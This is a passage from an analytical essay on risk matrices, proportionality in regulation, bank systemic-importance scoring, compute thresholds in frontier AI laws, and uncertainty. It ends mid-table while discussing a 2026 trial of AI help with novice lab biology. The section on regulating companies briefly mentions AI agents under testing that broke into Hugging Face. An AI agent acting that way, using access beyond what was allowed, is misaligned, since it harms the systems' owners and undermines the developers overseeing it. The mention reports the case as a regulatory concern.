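Suppose frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, and each axis changes from low to high at 0.5. A risk with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium, but frequency times severity is 0.065. A risk with a severity of 0.375 also has a frequency of 0.375, so the matrix rates it low, although its product is 0.14. Every medium risk on this line has a smaller product than every low one. A manager who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore always be wrong, whereas choosing at random would be right about half the time.

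This failure depends on where the risks fall in relation to the boundaries between bands, as well as on negative correlation. If z is 1.2, the correlation is just as strong, but every risk rated high is larger than every risk rated medium, so the matrix works perfectly. Eight to Late therefore goes too far in stating that a random ranking is better whenever the correlation is negative, whereas Cox claimed only that it can be.

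Negative correlation is still common enough to worry about. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it in many, if not most, uses of a matrix, because people have worked hard to make the most serious accidents rare.

### Testing matrices on data and on people

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, which made the problem more likely to appear. They found severe range compression, with risks rated low differing by a factor of 1,000. But among the real infections, every risk rated medium was larger than every risk rated low.

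Reversals appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections, using a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. This shows that the problem can occur with realistic numbers, but not how often it does. The researchers also used logarithmic bands, which are better than those in many of the matrices in use, and had only two real infections outside the low category.

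Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested whether people can read a risk matrix. In two randomised experiments, they showed 2,699 members of the public one or two imaginary flood risks, using the likelihood bands from the UK's national register. In the first experiment, people shown a standard matrix answered 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, not significantly different from the 7.2 answered correctly by people given a short paragraph instead.

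In the second experiment, some people saw bands labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, to show that each band was five times the one below. Their average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. The researchers also tried making the cells larger towards the top right. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet about the study, reports 11 correct answers out of 18 for the redesigned matrix and notes that the UK's 2020 register used its shape. Most of the improvement came from the labels, because people who saw them on an ordinary grid did almost as well.

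Neither study tested whether assessors choose the right cell. Ball and Watt (2013) tested this for leisure activities and travel in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, and found that assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings. The ratings were still widely scattered after long reflection, and Ball and Watt traced the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews. Thomas and his colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

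### Matrices as an aid to discussion

The consultant Julian Talbot defends risk matrices partly because they get people talking, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. Matrices also keep a workshop on track and fit a lot of information into one picture. Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings, but argues that the critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information people put into them.

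That is a fair reply to some of the criticism, since an assessor cannot sensibly place an event as vague as "IT failure" on any grid. But it does not answer the problem with risks A and B, which had precise definitions and exact inputs. The argument about discussion is stronger, because an engineer and a finance director who put the same risk in different cells may discover that they were imagining different accidents, regardless of what the score means.

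Vatanpour and colleagues similarly think a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. This is hard in risk-based regulation, where the purpose of a score is to decide who gets inspected. A regulator could still use a matrix in a meeting, then compare the leading risks in some other way before allocating money.

### When a few losses make up most of the total

Multiplying real quantities avoids the trouble with bands, but an expected loss can also be a poor guide. Suppose 90% of pesticide spills cost £10,000, 9% cost £100,000 and 0.9% cost £1 million, with each further tenfold increase in cost ten times as rare. Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme losses are rare but account for a large part of the total.

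Each level of cost adds £9,000 to the average. The average is about £18,000 if the assessor stops at £100,000, and about £45,000 if the assessor continues to £100 million. There must be a limit, because a spill can't destroy more than there is to destroy, but the average depends on where that limit is. Past records are little help, because there is about an 82% chance that a record of 20 spills includes none that cost £1 million or more, and the average in such a record would usually be far too low.

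The average also assumes that good years can make up for a bad one. A £10 million spill would bankrupt a warehouse owner with £1 million in the bank, however little the other spills cost.

An open-ended top band, like those in the UK's national register, makes the problem even harder to see. In JPT's example, a matrix gives a $20 million loss the same score as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what BP lost from the Macondo oil well blowout.

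### Rows that share a cause

A register gives each risk its own row, which makes it easy to forget that several could happen at once. Suppose risks A and B are both on the register of the same warehouse. They might be independent, or A might happen only when B does, for example because a flood causes both. The rows would look identical in either case, and the total expected loss would be £150 a year. The chance of a very bad year would be quite different:

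| Loss in one year | Chance if A and B are independent | Chance if A happens only with B |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 or more | 5.95% | 5% |
| £10,000 or more | 1% | 1% |
| £11,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

The shared cause makes the worst year 20 times as likely. With dozens of rows the difference can be far larger, and the combined harm may exceed the sum of the harms listed in each row. A waterworks that could cope with one polluted river intake might have no water to supply if floods polluted all its intakes.

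Shared causes also affect the choice of controls. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that working down a priority list may not give the best set of measures when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Suppose a town can afford two of three alarms, any one of which would give enough warning of a spill. Two work 90% of the time but fail together because they share a power supply. The third has its own supply and works 80% of the time. Ranking the alarms by reliability would select the first two, leaving the town without warning in 10% of spills. Replacing one of them with the third would reduce that to 2%.

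Adding up the scores for separate rows doesn't solve this. According to the international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. An assessor can also make a risk look smaller by splitting it. If risk B has five equally likely causes, and each gets its own row with a likelihood of 1%, every row scores 6 instead of 9.

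### Alternatives and the data they need

The smallest change to the scoring method is to use logarithmic scales, where each band covers the same multiple, such as a factor of ten, and to add the band numbers instead of multiplying them. If both scales use the same multiple, moving up one band on either adds one to the score and multiplies the expected loss by that multiple. The UK's national register does not quite meet this condition, because its likelihood bands go up roughly fivefold and its cost bands tenfold.

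The assessor needs to know each quantity only to within a factor of about ten, but has to define the bands clearly. Krisper describes a car safety standard that adds ranks on roughly logarithmic scales. The standard distinguishes situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" from those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where six times a year belongs. Moving a borderline case down one safety class can halve the development effort, which gives a manufacturer a strong reason to choose the lower rank.

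Krisper would replace matrices with Monte Carlo simulation. An expert gives a low and a high figure for the likelihood and loss of each risk, and a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times. If all we knew about risks A and B was their bands, and we treated every value in a band as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, A would be the larger risk in about three-quarters of the draws. That result is more useful than scores of 8 and 9 because it shows which risk is probably larger and how much doubt there is. The method doesn't need a long record of accidents, but the experts' ranges must be wide enough, and somebody has to decide which risks rise and fall together.

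Simulation results can be plotted as a loss exceedance curve, which shows the yearly chance of losing more than each amount. The table for A and B contains a few points from two such curves. A regulator can draw its risk tolerance on the same graph, perhaps accepting a 5% chance of losing £1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of losing £11,000. The warehouse would then be within the £11,000 limit if the two risks were independent, but well outside it if they shared a cause.

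A curve needs much more data than a matrix does. The regulator has to know how often losses of different sizes occur and how they depend on one another, and its information is usually worst for the largest losses. The curve still looks smooth there because the computer fills it in from an assumed distribution.

The matrix can also be repaired. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a method for hazard warnings that starts from probabilistic forecasts of severity or impact and lets forecasters check the warnings against what happened. This suits a weather service, which makes forecasts every day and soon finds out whether they were right. A regulator that sees one serious accident in ten years would need much longer to learn as much about its scores.

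## Matching the burden of rules to the size of the risk

After scoring a risk, however roughly, a regulator must still decide how much to demand of whoever creates it. Few people object to the principle that the burden should be proportionate to the risk, partly because proportionality covers three different decisions.

The simplest way to match the burden to the risk is to vary how often regulators inspect. Under identical rules, the pesticide warehouse might get a visit every five years and the pesticide factory one every year. APRA's tiers similarly determine how deeply supervisors look into each firm. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*, describe this as the original purpose of risk-based regulation, which some regulators later extended to wider strategic questions.

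Proportionality can also determine which duties apply to whom. For example, a law might require a permit only from businesses that store more than ten tonnes of pesticide. Mistakes in setting such a threshold are harder to correct than mistakes in how often to inspect. If a regulator has been visiting a site too rarely, it can send an inspector next week, but requiring a permit from a business that stores nine tonnes may take new legislation.

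In court, proportionality is a test of whether a measure goes further than its purpose requires. Under EU law, a measure must be suitable for its aim, and if several measures would work, the authority must choose the least onerous. An order to close a warehouse permanently would probably fail this test if the owner could repair its bund in a week. Judges don't always apply the test strictly. In the *Fedesa* case of 1990, the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, because the court would overturn such a measure only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate".

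### Scoring banks by the damage they would do

Banking rules scale duties to risk unusually exactly. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, scores the world's largest banks each year. Those above a cut-off are "global systemically important banks" and must hold extra capital. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, not how likely the failure is, so a cautious bank and a reckless one can get the same score. The extra capital is meant to make failure less likely at the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

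The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out 13 indicators in five categories, with each category worth 20% of the score. The last column below comes from the Committee's 2019 hypothetical example, which predates the trading volume indicator.

| Category | Indicators and their weights | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | 250 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad (10% each) | 62.5 |
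| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, securities issued (6.67% each) | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) | 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | 391.7 |

A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the total for a large sample of banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The example bank has exposures of €2,000 billion out of €80,000 billion, which is 2.5%, or 250 basis points. The overall score is the average of the five categories:

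(250 + 62.5 + 208.3 + 500 + 391.7) ÷ 5 = 282.5, rounded to 283

The bank's uncapped score for substitutability, which measures how hard it would be for others to take over its services, was about 837. The Committee caps this category at 500 because it found that the category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting. Without the cap, the bank's overall score would be 350 and it would need more capital.

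The cut-off score is 130. Scores above it fall into "buckets" 100 points wide, and the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* lists the surcharge for each bucket. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's assets, with each kind of asset weighted by its risk. The bank counts below come from the 2026 list in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

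| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The example bank is in bucket 2. If its risk-weighted assets were €600 billion, it would need an extra €9 billion of capital. The authorities try to keep the top bucket empty to deter further growth. If a bank outgrew the existing buckets, the Committee would add another.

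Supervisors can override the result only in exceptional cases. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while supervisors in other countries need a stronger justification to raise it. This is a sensible precaution, since a home supervisor may be tempted to set the requirement too low and a foreign one to set it too high. Only two banks moved in the 2026 list. BNP Paribas went up to 2% and the Japanese bank MUFG went down to 1% (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

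Because the scores are shares, they do not rise when the whole industry grows. A bank with €2 trillion of exposures would have scored about 302 for size at the end of 2013 but 178 at the end of 2024, because the sample's total had grown from about €66 trillion to €112 trillion. This keeps the list manageable without changing the cut-off, which dates from 2012. But if every bank doubled its lending to every other bank, no score would change, even though each failure would do more damage.

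### Smaller on the last day of the year

Most of the indicators record a bank's position at the end of its financial year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days. Suppose a bank scores 240 and holds 3.75% of the sample's privately traded derivatives. If it halves them for the last week of December, its score falls by about 12 points, to 228. This moves it into bucket 1 and reduces its capital requirement by €3 billion (again on risk-weighted assets of €600 billion). It can rebuild the position in January.

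The Basel Committee calls this window-dressing. It consulted on a remedy in *Global systemically important banks* (2024), where it describes the practice as "unacceptable" and says it could disrupt financial markets. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the Committee found sizeable adjustments around year-end, particularly in derivatives, and attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window-dressing. The Committee also cited a working paper in which Naylor, Corrias and Welz claim causal evidence for the effect.

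Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the evidence was not robust. Their members would bear the cost of any change, but an S&P analyst quoted in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* also pointed out that the Committee had admitted some uncertainty in the data.

The Basel Committee (2024) proposed to score banks on their average values over the year. With a daily average, halving a position for one week would lower the reported figure by only about 1%. The analyst thought some form of averaging was highly likely, but not before January 2027. US regulators announced updates to the surcharge for the eight American banks in March 2026. *G-Sib capital surcharge*, an article on Risk.net, examines how indexing and averaging would change those banks' incentives.

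Averaging would leave the steps between buckets in place, so a bank that scores 231 would still have a good reason to lose two points. But it would have to stay smaller all year, and its failure would then do slightly less damage.

### The sites nobody visits

Most of the sites that a regulator oversees are far from its highest priorities. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, studied how the environmental agencies of England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and Ireland dealt with such sites. A "low risk" was one that an agency treated as a low priority, and the danger was not always small. The agencies agreed on how to rate septic tanks and dry cleaners, but disagreed on peat harvesting and even coal-fired power stations.

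Small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a factory releases 500 kilograms of a pollutant into a river each year, and 2,000 farms upstream each release 2 kilograms when they wash out their milking parlours. The farms together release eight times as much as the factory, but a regulator that ranks individual sites will always visit the factory first. If it ranked activities instead, washing milking parlours would rank first. In this case, what the regulator counts as one risk matters more than how accurately it scores each risk.

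A site's risk can also rise while nobody is looking. Black and Baldwin sort low risks by whether they depend on controls and whether they are likely to change or accumulate before the regulator's next review. The examples here are invented:

| | Stable | May change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Low even without controls | A shop that stores a few litres of bleach | One of the 2,000 farms |
| Low only because of controls | The pesticide warehouse, with a sound bund and settled staff | The same warehouse after a takeover |

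An ordinary risk score could put all four in the same band.

The four agencies mostly used the same tools for low risks as for high ones, but less often. Officials thought they were generally good at noticing changes in risk, but many also said it was very difficult and often happened only after a complaint. Complaints work well for obvious pollution, such as a river turning purple, but they are nearly useless for pollution that trickles in from thousands of fields. Officials in strategic posts were less satisfied with their agencies' performance than field officers were.

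Black and Baldwin cite research suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between them make little or no difference to how fast compliance declines. They list 22 regulatory tools, including random inspections, general rules that need no permit, publicity campaigns and sampling the water downstream. In one scheme, the Environment Agency cut its own visits to certain pig and poultry farms from twice a year to once every three years, and relied on annual inspections by the companies that already audited farms for supermarkets. Officials said the scheme was working well, but it was very new then.

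LSE's *Risk based regulation* proposes choosing among these tools according to the operator as well as the risk. A farmer who doesn't know the rules needs advice, while one who knows but ignores them needs enforcement, even if both farms leak the same amount. The paper describes its own matrix for making this choice, called GRID, and a companion survey, GRAF, that an agency uses to review its own performance.

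Ireland used both for septic tanks. The European Court of Justice had ruled that the country was breaking EU law on inspecting them. The Irish Environmental Protection Agency responded with a national inspection plan based on the two professors' method, and the European Commission approved it. Owners had to register their tanks, which shifted some of the work of disclosing risks from inspectors to owners. LSE wrote its account to demonstrate the influence of its own research. It reports that agencies adopted the method and liked it, which is weaker evidence than cleaner water would be. Baldwin and Black also note that the Irish agency first classified septic tanks on operational grounds, until political accountability overrode those grounds; the court judgment did more to raise the tanks' priority than any score had.

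### Which AI developers the laws cover

Lawmakers have to decide who frontier AI laws cover before anyone can reliably measure which models are dangerous, so they rely on proxies. The main one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) the model is trained on. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

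The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers). DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of that. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and can argue that the model is an exception.

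The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Act's criteria include:

- the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- its results on tests of ability, and how autonomous it is
- the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU are registered users.

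California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It reserves its heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures after amendments. Illinois also combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The revenue test spares universities and start-ups, but also any company that has raised billions from investors and not yet sold anything.

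The European threshold is a presumption, so officials can correct it case by case. The Californian threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the law does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it proves to be, unless the legislature changes the number.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency rises threefold every year, the compute needed for a given level of ability after *t* years is:

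compute needed = 10^25 ÷ 3^t

If efficiency triples each year, work that once needed 10^25 operations needs about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. A new model could then do whatever made the old one worrying while using less than 4% of the European computing threshold.

Nobody knows precisely how fast better algorithms are reducing the compute that language models need. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

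| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^22 |

Aaron Scher gave a much higher estimate on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, arguing that the compute needed to match an earlier model might be falling as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a requirement of 10^25 operations would fall to 10^23 in little more than a year. However, comparisons between finished models include gains from better data and from copying stronger models. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured progress depends on training at large scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly. The table may therefore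 overstate how far the requirement falls for the smallest training runs.

Meanwhile computing power gets cheaper, so more developers can cross any fixed threshold. This makes it unclear whether to raise or lower the threshold. A regulator that wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger has to keep lowering it, while one that wants to cover only the most advanced models has to keep raising it. Lowering it soon becomes impractical, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and a systemic-risk threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cover a large share of the models that the special category was supposed to leave out.

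The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. A California state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature.

The computation used to train a model is also getting harder to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count the operations used to generate artificial training data, or those lost when a training run fails and has to restart. The preamble to the EU AI Act says that operations used to generate artificial data count. California's definition mentions fine-tuning and other later changes to a model, but not artificial data, so the same model could have a higher total under the EU's rules than under California's. A developer close to the threshold would have a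 reason to prefer the lower figure, as banks do when regulators measure them at the end of the year.

Training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and usually does better if it has more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. They object that training compute is becoming less closely related to what a model can do, though they don't object to proxies in general, which the law uses all the time.

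### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Some writers think regulating AI is more like regulating banks than medicines. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, an AI developer might let a rival steal its methods, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or use a model internally that it never releases. It might also own two models that are fairly harmless separately, one a skilled autonomous agent and the other knowledgeable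 about biological weapons. Rules applied to one model at a time would not cover any of these risks.

A company-based law would also avoid the question of what counts as a new model, which arises because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between. The approach would also cover models still in testing, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested.

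Another option is to apply the law directly to any model with a dangerous ability. This would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, although it sounds like the most proportionate rule. It would also require regulators to know in advance which abilities to name, and the authors want regulation partly to find that out.

California's law is already a compromise between the two approaches, because training a large model triggers it but the duties fall on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a compromise could be a sensible intermediate step.

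A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. The authors reply that banking and labour law have long treated companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. This is fairly convincing, and California's rule on affiliates combines their revenue in the same way. Their definition of the spending that counts is weaker. It covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reasoning comparable to a typical human's, and companies could argue for years about what that includes. A count of operations would be harder to dispute.

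They expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is true if the aim is to keep covering the leading companies. If the aim is to find every developer that can build something as dangerous as today's best models, the spending threshold would go out of date as fast as the compute threshold does, because a fixed sum buys more ability every year. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, even if computers got no cheaper.

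Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. They accept that rules for the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, though they think such rules would still be needed. They say they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are most confident in supporting heavy spending to make infrastructure harder to attack, which would help no matter who built the model.

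## Hazards that are poorly characterised

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for risk because nobody can tell them how likely a given model is to cause a disaster. That likelihood may be unknown because there are no records, because people disagree about what counts as a disaster, or because nobody has thought of the disaster yet. An accurate register entry would look different in each case.

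### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. People can measure a chance by symmetry, as with a fair die, or by counting many similar cases, as an insurer does with house fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a much larger factory has no similar cases to count. The manufacturer will still form an opinion of the odds, but Knight thought this was quite different from a measured probability. He used the distinction to explain profit, arguing that a firm can insure against a measured risk but has to bear uncertainty itself.

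Knight's manufacturer at least knows what might happen. Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy, separated knowledge of outcomes from knowledge of probabilities, for example in *Keep it complex* (2010). This gives four states, shown here with the pesticide warehouse:

| | Probabilities known | Probabilities not known |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes known and agreed** | Risk: a common pesticide, many similar warehouses | Uncertainty: the same pesticide behind a new type of bund |
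| **Outcomes disputed or unknown** | Ambiguity: regular spills that kill trout but harm no people | Ignorance: a new compound that nobody has tested |

Ambiguity is the least intuitive of the four. Everyone may accept that a spill will kill some trout every 20 years, but the angling club may call this a disaster and the warehouse owner a nuisance. More data on spills won't settle that disagreement. (Economists often use "ambiguity" for what Stirling calls uncertainty.) Ignorance is the most troublesome because nobody can estimate the probability of an effect that nobody has thought to look for, as was once true of PFOA weakening children's response to vaccines.

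In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), John Kay and Mervyn King use the title phrase for situations that people cannot describe well enough for probabilities to make sense. One of their examples is a 2011 meeting at which Barack Obama's advisers gave widely different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was in a certain house in Pakistan. Obama concluded that the chance was 50-50. Kay and King think the numbers obscured how little anyone knew. They argue that decision-makers should first ask "What is going on here?" and then look for a plan that would work under several different answers.

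### What a register can truthfully hold

| State | Likelihood column | Impact column | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A frequency, and the number of cases behind it | Measured losses | An expected loss or a loss curve |
| Uncertainty | A range, or a blank with the reason | The estimated loss in a described scenario | A range of scores |
| Ambiguity | A frequency | One entry for each view of the harm | One score for each view, with a note of who holds it |
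| Ignorance | Blank | Blank | None |

A row in the register can still be useful under ignorance, but it has to describe a source of danger instead of an event. For the untested compound, it could record how long the compound lasts in water, who is watching for dead fish, and whether the town has a second water supply. The UK government defines a risk as a potential future event, so an official who followed that definition strictly would leave the row out.

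A spreadsheet that multiplies likelihood by impact usually treats a blank score as zero, so the least understood hazards drop to the bottom of the list. A regulator could avoid this by listing unscored hazards separately and setting aside some staff time for them.

### Can a decision-maker always name a probability?

Many statisticians and philosophers reject Knight's distinction. In the Bayesian tradition of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, a probability is a degree of belief, which people reveal by how they bet. Suppose a supervisor must choose between a bet that pays £100 if pesticide reaches the river this year and one that pays £100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. If she prefers the river bet when two balls are red and the bag bet when four are, her probability of a spill is around 3%. Her beliefs must also obey the rules of probability, or someone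 could sell her a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

This argument is strong when applied to regulators, because they cannot avoid acting. Say a bund costs £4,500 a year and would stop nine in ten spills, each costing £1 million. It is worth building if the yearly chance of a spill is above 0.5%:

£4,500 ÷ (0.9 × £1,000,000) = 0.005

A regulator who doesn't require the bund because the probability is unknown makes the same choice as one who thinks the probability is below 0.5%.

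In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which sensible people do not seem to use a single probability. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. If they had a single probability for each colour, they would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%. Savage's followers regard this preference as a mistake, while others think it is a reasonable response to knowing less about the second urn.

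Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) defines probabilities through betting without requiring a single number. A person's lower probability for a spill is the most she would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the spill happens. Her upper probability is the least she would accept to sell such a ticket. Standard Bayesian theory requires the two prices to be equal. Walley allows a gap between them, which nobody can exploit because she can decline to trade at prices within it and lose nothing.

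If the supervisor's range for a spill is 1% to 5%, she should require the bund, since every value is above 0.5%. If it is 0.1% to 0.3%, she shouldn't. If it is 0.1% to 5%, the evidence doesn't show whether she should require it, and she needs another rule, such as planning for the highest probability in the range or paying for a study before deciding.

Bayesians can fairly reply that the supervisor still has to guess the ends of the range. A range wide enough to reflect the supervisor's uncertainty may also be too wide to be useful. Someone who starts with 0% to 100%, and takes every opinion in between seriously, can watch the warehouse for ten years and still be unable to narrow the range, because some of those opinions are held too firmly for any evidence to change them.

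The Bayesians seem right that a regulator should work out what probability its choice implies and ask whether anyone believes it. But people who use the register also need to know whether "3%" came from data on hundreds of warehouses or from a hunch, because a new study is much more likely to change the hunch. A Bayesian can express this difference by spreading belief over many possible spill rates, but a register with a single likelihood column can't record it.

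### Precaution without a probability

The precautionary principle is meant for cases like these, but it has several versions. The Rio Declaration (1992) has a weak version, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) has a much stronger version, which says that activities should not go ahead when their potential harm to nature is not fully understood.

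In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the weak version of the precautionary principle is sensible but obvious, and that the strong version forbids everything, including precautions. If a government bans a pesticide, farmers may lose crops or switch to an unstudied compound. Nobody fully understands the effects of the ban either, so the strong version, applied consistently, would forbid both allowing the pesticide and banning it. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

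Defenders have answered this in three ways:

- **Limit it to catastrophes.** Sunstein himself supports a version of this, in which a regulator that cannot assign probabilities pays particular attention to the worst outcomes. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if there are no reliable probabilities, the other options have unacceptable but realistic outcomes, and the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
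- **Apply the same standard to the precaution.** Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that evidence good enough to justify a ban must not also be good enough to rule the ban out. A plausible way for the pesticide to poison a town would justify a ban unless there was an equally plausible way for the ban to do something just as bad.
- **Treat it as a rule about who supplies the evidence.** The EU's REACH system works partly like this, since a company has to provide data before it can sell a chemical in quantity.

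The third answer is the most practical, because it lets us settle who pays for the next study without assuming what it will find. Gardiner's version fits some hazards well but is hard to apply to frontier AI, because anyone who expects AI to cure major diseases will not agree that there is little to gain. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes a technology that could bring both extraordinary benefits and unprecedented harms.

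### Biological misuse and the 2026 trial

Carpenter and colleagues think frontier AI goes beyond Knight's uncertainty, because nobody can list all the harmful events. This is true of AI as a whole, but some of its hazards are much better understood than others.

Biological misuse is easy to describe: somebody uses an AI model to help make a dangerous pathogen and then releases it. People know roughly what an epidemic does, but not how likely one is to start this way, so the hazard is mostly a case of what Stirling calls uncertainty. The event depends on a chain of steps, and researchers can test some of them separately.

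*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks in a real laboratory without instruction. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence for producing a virus, and the researchers used a harmless stand-in for the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

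Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant in the main analysis. They also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

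So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

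It would be a mistake to enter 5.2% in the likelihood column, although it would fit neatly into band 4 of the UK's national register. It is the share of volunteers who completed some laboratory tasks, while the register asks for the chance of an attack within two years. The trial can only suggest how much AI would change that chance. The starting figures below are invented, and the calculation assumes that AI changes neither the number of people who try nor their success at other steps:

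| Chance of an attack without AI | × 0.74 | × 1.42 | × 2.62 | UK bands covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
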